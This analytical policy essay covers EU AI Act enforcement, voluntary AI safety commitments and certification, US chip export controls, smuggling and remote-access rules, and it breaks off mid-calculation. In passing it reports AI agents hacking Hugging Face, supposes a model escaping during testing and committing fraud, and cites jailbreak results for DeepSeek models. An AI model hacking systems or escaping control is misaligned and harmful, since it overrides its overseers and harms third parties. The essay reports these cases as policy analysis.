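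A draft EU procedure from October 2026 would make it difficult for a company to delay an investigation until it is too late to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission therefore did question companies that had not engaged with it, but those requests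 covered training data and copyright, not catastrophic risk.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI providers, so he may have had closer knowledge of the requests. He adds that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, according to Mondaq, but Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to answer.

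Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, so the first round shows that the Commission will write to non-signatories, but does not yet show that it can change what they do.

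It may also be short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, insists that the EU has the tools it needs, and a scientific panel of 60 experts supports its work.

The EU AI Act reaches some developers who sign no voluntary commitments. A foreign provider generally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A company that substantially modifies a systemic-risk model can become responsible for the new version and must then notify the Commission.

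The duties apply only to models on the EU market, so a foreign developer can avoid them by not offering its model there. The EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or offices in the EU, and withdrawing an open-weight model from the market does not delete the copies people already have. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

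### When there is no law behind the promise

Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at the firm William Fry doubted how voluntary the Code was. They contrasted the support for signatories who fall short with the position of companies that stay out. Their complaint is reasonable from a company's point of view, but the pressure on non-signatories also makes the Code more useful than a bare pledge, because a company that refuses to sign still has the same underlying duties and must prove its compliance differently. The Commission can go further and approve a code by a formal legal act, which would make it valid throughout the EU.

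The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has nothing comparable. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Each promised internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement.

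The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase that also appears in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). A signatory that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, while a developer that never signed would not have broken any promise. Neither would face a fine under the Accord. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the Accord with European law in its headline.

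Yet Meta and xAI both signed the Accord, although Meta had refused the EU Code and xAI had accepted only one of its chapters. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the careful and careless developers, because more companies will make a promise if breaking it has milder consequences. Pressure from the White House may explain the signatures equally well.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used detailed criteria to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

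A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, so those zeros may show only a lack of disclosure. But without an outside check, a customer cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is secure. The external auditors under the Accord could help if the companies let them publish their findings.

Voluntary standards have a longer record in older industries. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, which King and Lenox considered its main weakness. The chemical industry differs from AI in many ways, but the result is a reason not to treat membership as evidence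 of better conduct.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a voluntary certification scheme designed to make joining worthwhile. A legislature would set up a public commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish technical standards for safety and security, and developers could choose which certifier to join. The certifier would audit its members every year.

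In return, a certified developer would receive a safe harbour from tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. If a criminal used its model to defraud somebody, the victim could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm caused by the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during a test and began defrauding people. A certifier could revoke the protection of a member that broke the rules.

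When developers can choose their certifier, they may choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes letting the commission cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove all its members' protection from lawsuits. If one member's badly supervised model caused a disaster, the others could lose their protection too, so every developer has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and the commission might hesitate to use it on a certifier whose members included the largest AI companies.

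Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. A legislature could, for example, limit the safe harbour to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Or it could let victims sue but have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. He concedes that some companies would probably stay out if offered only this presumption.

The scheme depends on companies fearing lawsuits, even though Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern frontier AI, partly because judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards. The safe harbour would be worth little if courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse, so a legislature that wanted more developers to join could make liability stricter for those outside. It would also have to accept that some victims could no longer claim compensation from a certified company,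 which is usually the party best able to pay.

California lawmakers have considered a similar exchange. SB 813, introduced in the state senate in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. As introduced, neither bill would force a developer to seek certification, although AB 1405 could make certificates easier to trust.

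Illinois SB 315 instead makes audits compulsory. A developer covered by such a law cannot avoid the audit by declining a benefit, so adverse selection largely disappears among companies within the state's jurisdiction. Developers with no business in Illinois can still ignore it.

### How much does compulsion add?

RAND researchers compared four ways of getting AI companies to improve their security. They interviewed experts, reviewed the literature and studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The ratings below are their judgements of what each approach would achieve in AI, where nobody has yet tried most of them.

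| Approach in Mitch and colleagues | Who takes part | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer above a risk threshold | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers who want to sell to the US government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers who volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
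| Self-regulation with government help | Developers who choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings for compliance and security fall together. Mitch and colleagues explain that a voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements modest or companies will not join, so it loses both coverage and strictness. An industry scheme has some advantages, since companies know how their systems work and may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. But Mitch and colleagues expect the fear of looking bad without a certificate to be a fairly weak incentive.

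The high rating for government standards assumes that the developer is within the government's reach.

Security certification can still reduce the danger from developers who stay out, by making it harder for them to steal a frontier model's weights. This is one of the few ways certifying a cooperative company affects a hostile developer who will never apply. According to Mitch and colleagues, the compulsory regime offers the best chance of protection against theft by states.

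### Can voluntary standards prepare the way for law?

Defenders of certification can accept that it misses the least careful developers and still think it worth having. A legislature that wants to require audits needs tests that work, people who can run them and some agreement on what counts as adequate care. Voluntary schemes can develop these while lawmakers are still debating. Ball hopes that competing certifiers will also find better ways to supervise AI, perhaps with the help of AI systems, and expects leading companies' practices to become a benchmark for others.

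The EU Code already works somewhat like this. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code, which means it judges them against a text they rejected. Meta, which did not sign, has therefore only partly avoided the Code's standards.

But the EU had passed the AI Act before the experts wrote the Code. The example shows that voluntary standards can fill in the details of an existing law. It is weaker evidence that a voluntary scheme will lead to a law where none exists. A voluntary scheme could also make a law less likely, because companies can point to it as a reason why legislation is unnecessary. And if companies dominate the drafting, lawmakers may later copy standards that were lenient from the start.

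A stronger argument for starting voluntary certification early is that it trains auditors. A government can pass a law within months of a disaster, but it cannot train experienced auditors that quickly. If voluntary certification has already paid for their training, a compulsory regime could begin work much sooner.

### The risk that certification leaves

Certified developers can still be dangerous. OpenAI had signed the EU Code about a year before its AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that Stan recalls in describing the start of EU enforcement. The case shows that a company can accept a safety code and still lose control of its systems. It is not a fair test of the Commission's new powers, because the Commission did not yet have them.

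Most of the remaining risk may still come from outside the scheme, as in the earlier example with five developers. A more demanding certificate could even raise the total risk if it drove a member out. Increasing the benefit of certification could lower the total risk, but only if the outsider wants what the certifier offers.

Binding law in a large market improves on voluntary standards, but only for companies that want to sell there. Secret violations are harder still to deal with, because a certifier mostly learns about the models a company chooses to declare. An auditor without records of computing power could visit a company's offices every year and never discover an undeclared training run.

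## How far do export controls on chips hold a developer back?

A developer that doesn't seek certification still needs chips, and only a few companies supply the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Two Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits beside the processor. If these companies refuse a buyer, it has no equally good supplier to turn to. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, now relies on Chinese factories that lack the most advanced lithography machines.

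### How the controls work

Under American export rules, a company that wants to send a controlled chip to China must first ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS reviews the request either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means it nearly always refuses. It considers who the buyer is and how the chips might help the buyer's country's military, so a laboratory can't earn access by testing its models more carefully.

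The foreign direct product rule brings much of what TSMC and ASML make under American law, even though neither company is American. It covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need an American licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

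A factory can apply the rule only if it knows who its customer is. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's AI chips, after intermediaries concealed where the dies were going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since required factories, in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. A factory can rebut this presumption with data from a designer that BIS trusts or, in some cases, by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

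### Which chips need a licence

BIS sorts chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip processes.

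Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, a chip from 2022, lists a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for calculations with many zeros, which Nvidia says doubles the normal speed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ignores the shortcut when it calculates total processing performance (TPP), which leaves 1,979 trillion. The data sheet already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so no further doubling is needed, and the TPP is 1,979 times the bit length of 8, or 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers because the chip runs half as fast but the bit length is twice as large.

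A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS also tests performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise, a designer could split the H100 into four smaller chips with a TPP of 3,958 each and sell them as a set. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so the whole chip and each quarter would have a density of about 19.4. Any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600. The designer would have to split the H100 into ten pieces to get below that TPP, and reconnecting them would add expense and reduce speed. Less dense chips face intermediate thresholds.

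Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit just under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, below a threshold of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below a threshold of 3.2. The later H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory, has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* cites an estimate of only about twice the performance. Both figures can be right, because answering users' questions often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates, and the H20 has fast memory. TPP is a better guide to a chip's value for training than for running a finished model.

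### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment that October. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia 

then made the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links, and sold it legally in China until the rules changed. In October 2023, BIS replaced the old criteria with simpler ones based on total processing performance and performance density (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Within months, Nvidia had developed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

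In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips nearly everywhere, with exemptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It had blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but reversed that decision in July. Nvidia gained little from the reversal. Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from the company's products, and Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* puts H20 sales at about $50 million for the following quarter.

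In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. According to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, BIS changed its policy in January 2026 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chinese buyers could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers, a US laboratory had to test the chips first, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, 150,000 of them for the internet company Tencent, but none had shipped by then.

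Some H200s shipped later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The Financial Express cites Reuters reporting that another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Most of those can't be in the quarterly figure, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the company gave no reason, and that Washington had never allowed sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

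### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained three measures on chips (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would target smuggling.

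On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had approved adding all three to the final defence bill, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, had given the last consent needed. Congress had not released or voted on the final text, so the late changes are known only from people close to the negotiations. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, though the margin can be thin. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

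As introduced in December 2025, the U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would cancel existing licences for China and block new ones until the government had delivered a national security strategy on chips. After that, BIS would have to send each application to two committees at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could stop a sale by joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so the review would give Congress information and time more than control. The bill would also cover chips with fast memory or fast links, whatever their TPP. The H20 would be covered because its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the bill's threshold is 1,400.

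Eastland says the newer version would ban chips of Blackwell calibre for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would permanently ban the most advanced chips. They may be describing different drafts. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 could end in June 2028, and whoever held power then would decide what followed.

The Match Act matters more for the chips China can make itself. ASML still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed it to allow servicing with American permission. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so the effect of this change will depend on how often the United States grants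 permission.

### Has China run short of computing power?

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 large clusters, found 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their chips, so its figure for China could be too low. American companies spend far more on data centres, so they would probably lead even without export controls, though perhaps by less.

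China's domestic production has not made up for the chips it cannot import. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total output had about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and expected that figure to fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Kessler was speaking about his own agency's policy and McGuire supports the controls, so both had some interest in concluding that the controls work. Outsiders cannot count Huawei's chips, and the estimates depend heavily on how many usable chips its suppliers get from each silicon wafer and how much high-bandwidth memory they can obtain.

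Even if Kessler's number is too low by half, the licences that BIS had granted by May 2026 covered more than twice as many chips as Huawei made in 2025. The licensed chips were also better, and far from obsolete. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Asianet Newsable, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation in December 2025. For now, US and Chinese government decisions about American chips probably affect Chinese developers' computing power more than Huawei's production does.

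### How many chips get through anyway?

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He blamed a supply chain in which chips pass through several owners before they reach a data centre, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His explanation fits the way the industry works, since server makers and cloud companies handle the chips after Nvidia has sold them, though it is also convenient for Nvidia.

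The amount smuggled is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much more went unreported. Their median is not far below Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's output in 2025. If the median is about right, smuggling was a major source of advanced chips for China, but at the bottom of the range it was a minor one.

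Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for schemes that investigators found. Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved about $160 million of Nvidia chips. The March 2026 case over servers made by the American company Supermicro involved about $2.5 billion, roughly the same as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its autumn quarter. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the two sums would buy about 5,000 and 83,000 chips, although the second number is too high because the $2.5 billion also covers other server components. A count of known cases in February 2026 would have missed the Supermicro scheme, which was nearly 16 times the size of Gatekeeper by dollar value. Prosecutions therefore give a minimum for total smuggling but little indication of how much more there is. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing.

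Developers can also get round the controls without smuggling, by renting chips abroad. In his opening statement at the hearing, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting was largely legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026, so estimates of smuggling don't include those chips.

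How much the leakage matters depends on what the controls are for. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. By Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, there are enough smuggled chips to equip 68 clusters of that size. If enforcement stopped nine chips in ten, enough would remain for six or seven clusters. That would be a great success if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, but it would do little to rule out a single covert project. Frontier training now takes far more chips than V3 did, and a cluster of smuggled chips that size is harder to assemble and easier to notice, but older models keep getting easier to reproduce.

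### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open models are about 4 months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. Because most of the strongest open models are Chinese, people often treat these figures as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps differ slightly, since American companies can also publish their models' weights and Chinese companies can keep their best models private.

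Comparisons of this kind use release dates, so they understate the gap if American laboratories finish a model and then hold it back for months of testing. A public leaderboard can also understate the gap. For example, Kimi K3's first place for coding in July showed only that it was very good at coding.

The American government found a clearer lead when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. The American models did better on almost every test. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. This suggests that the gap depends a good deal on the task. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, and the results are now more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

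### Did the controls fail?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening export controls did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models. They say the gap narrowed, perhaps because scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories to build cheaper models and give them away. They also cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, where Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent to about 61 percent among the top models. That large rise is better evidence that the models are cheap and open than that they are capable, because a business can prefer a cheap model that is six months behind.

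The narrowing is better evidence, but measuring it from October 2022 makes it look stronger than it is. ChatGPT did not exist then, and Chinese companies had barely begun to build products like it. They would probably have caught up somewhat under any policy, because they had plenty of published research to learn from and many American models to distil. The controls were also weak for their first year. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023, so V3's success is little evidence of what the tighter rules can do.

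Effective controls may also produce a gap of only a few months. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, counting both additional chips and better methods, and a follower always has 1/*k* as much, the follower reaches any given level ln *k* / ln *g* years after the leader. For example, *g* is 12 if training compute quadruples each year and methods become three times as efficient. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute is then 6.7 months behind, and one with a tenth is 11 months behind. Each time the follower's compute halves, the gap grows by just 3.3 months.

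In the survey of large clusters, China had a fifth as much computing power as the United States, which on these assumptions means a gap of about 8 months. The measured gaps are a little shorter, at 4 to 7 months, which is consistent with Chinese laboratories making up some ground through distillation or better methods. This check is rough, because it uses national totals rather than the compute of any single laboratory, and the growth rates are assumed. Still, it shows that even a large shortage of chips causes only a short delay when the frontier moves this fast, so a gap of a few months is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

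The calculation does not show that the controls caused the shortage. If China would have had twice as much compute without them, they account for about 3 months of the gap, but they account for none of it if lack of money or electricity would have held Chinese companies to the same amount anyway. The second possibility is hard to believe, because the demand for licences and the sums in the smuggling cases suggest that buyers need more chips than they can get legally. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money.

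Graylin and Rosenwasser's point about scarcity would count against the controls if scarcity made Chinese laboratories more inventive, and it may have. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories with many more chips could use them too. An efficiency gain that everyone shares reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, but it doesn't close the gap between a developer with many chips and one with few.

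A good test would compare similar Chinese laboratories that gained or lost access to chips for reasons unrelated to how good the laboratories were. The H200 licences came close to creating such a test, because some companies got about 10,000 chips each while others' orders sat in Hong Kong. If the companies with new chips release noticeably stronger models in 2027 than rivals who were level with them before, then a lack of compute had held them back and the controls had been working. If they don't, something else was the limit. But BIS and Beijing did not choose buyers at random, and the largest companies may have received chips because they were already the strongest. Knowing how much compute went into each model would also help, but most developers keep that secret.

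The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would have required an analysis of what China's AI could do if the country relied entirely on its own chips and machines. It would also have required American intelligence agencies to judge whether Beijing would reduce its efforts to make chips if it could buy American ones.

### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia and its American competitor AMD told officials that overly broad restrictions could speed up the development of Chinese chips and shut American companies out of the market, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology and American buyers get the best chips first. A Chinese laboratory that trains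 on Nvidia's chips also writes software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei. On this view, selling somewhat older chips keeps China dependent and deprives Huawei of customers whose money and experience would help it improve.

For years, export controls let Nvidia's large and growing trade with China continue. Its Chinese sales rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. China's share of its revenue fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 7.6 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, but much of that decline comes from Nvidia's growth elsewhere.

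Beijing's behaviour is a serious problem for Nvidia's argument. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, and when Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing discouraged or limited purchases to protect demand for domestic chips. China's government does not want to depend on American technology, and it can limit that dependence by restricting purchases. Nvidia could reply that the controls themselves made Beijing worry about relying on American chips, and that a steady supply from the start would have left it less worried. It is too late to test that, and the H20 reversals can only have added to the worry.

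The argument also depends on whether controls on chipmaking machines hold. If Huawei cannot get many good chips made, it gains little from having the Chinese market to itself, because it cannot fill the orders. If it can get the machines, it can supply the customers Nvidia would have served. Blocking Nvidia's chips while ASML and others keep supplying Chinese factories is therefore the worst combination for the United States, and this is the best reason for considering the Match Act alongside the ban on chips.

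### The risk that chip controls leave

Chip controls affect developers under another state's law who need a lot of computing power. They don't restrain an American company that declines to sign a voluntary code, or someone who downloads a model and uses a few chips to remove its safeguards. They may restrain a foreign military programme less than they restrain a commercial laboratory, because a state short of chips can give its own programme priority.

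Export controls do not make the developers they slow down more careful. When CAISI used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A shortage of chips does not explain that difference, and more chips would not necessarily remove it. The shortage could make safety slightly worse, since safety testing also uses compute and a developer that is behind may prefer to use it for catching up. With the controls in place, developers outside the rules gain each dangerous ability some months later than they otherwise would, which helps only if somebody uses those months to prepare.

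The controls also depend on one government's willingness to maintain them. Within a year the United States went from refusing exports of the H200 to approving hundreds of thousands of chips of that class, and then Nvidia stopped selling them while Congress prepared a ban. Any chips that had already arrived remain, and data-centre chips work for years. BIS cannot learn from a licence requirement applied at the border who uses them afterwards, or for what.

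## Can computing power be monitored once the chips are sold?

To monitor chips after they are sold, a government has to find out where each chip is, who rents time on it, and whether anyone is running an undeclared data centre. These are separate tasks. Confirming that a chip is in Malaysia, as its owner says, would not show whether a company in Shanghai is renting it remotely, and complete rental records would not reveal a data centre full of unregistered chips.

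### Who is renting the chips?

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where a bank establishes who a customer is and who really owns the business before opening an account. A company that rents out computing power can do the same and also ask what the customer wants to train. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware by how close they are to practical use, and considers these checks technically straightforward for any one provider.

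Cloud providers bill for chip-hours, so they already have records of how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips connect to each other. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Power use and network traffic also give clues to what the chips are doing. Software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but this was in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

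The main weakness of these checks is that a developer can divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only its own part.

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could apparently rent American chips in a third country without breaking American law. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS discouraged some rentals in its May 2025 guidance, which treated training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible military use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A January 2026 rule required approved Chinese buyers of American chips to screen their own remote users (Federal Register, 2026). But neither measure clearly stopped a Chinese laboratory from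 renting chips in Singapore to train a commercial model.

Such rentals may have become a large part of China's supply. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimated remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These projections depend on an estimate of China's total computing power, which outsiders can't measure well.

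At the growth rates assumed earlier for chip controls, a developer that lost a quarter of its computing power would fall only about six weeks further behind. But a laboratory that trains mostly on rented chips could lose much more than a quarter. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to export to China. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

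### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or about twenty other places, most of them under American arms embargoes. TPP is BIS's usual measure of chip performance, and BIS adds it up across all the chips that those companies can use.

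The rule covers several ways of staying under the limit. Separate data centres that pool their work count as one, even if only a digital link connects them. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies to customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

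Chip sellers therefore have to know their customers' customers. A seller should obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls each one, and be able to show these checks to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives sellers a reason to ask questions that BIS would otherwise have to ask every foreign data centre itself.

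These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting that much capacity to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs a licence. A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that such chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report each month's shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. Other law firms leave it out, perhaps because chips bound for most of the Middle East already needed licences.

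The rule has gaps. A data centre may serve Chinese companies above the limit if it runs only systems that recommend products or content and the supplier reports this to BIS. Chips inside the United States have not been exported, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't cover them. A 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. BIS will also consider applications case by case, so a data centre that exceeds the limit may still get permission.

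### What can a developer train below the limit?

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the limit of 12 million. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, a customer may rent fewer chips if they are faster, but the total processing power allowed stays about the same.

At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training runs achieve only part of this peak, so suppose that a developer gets 40 percent of it and trains for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

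757 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

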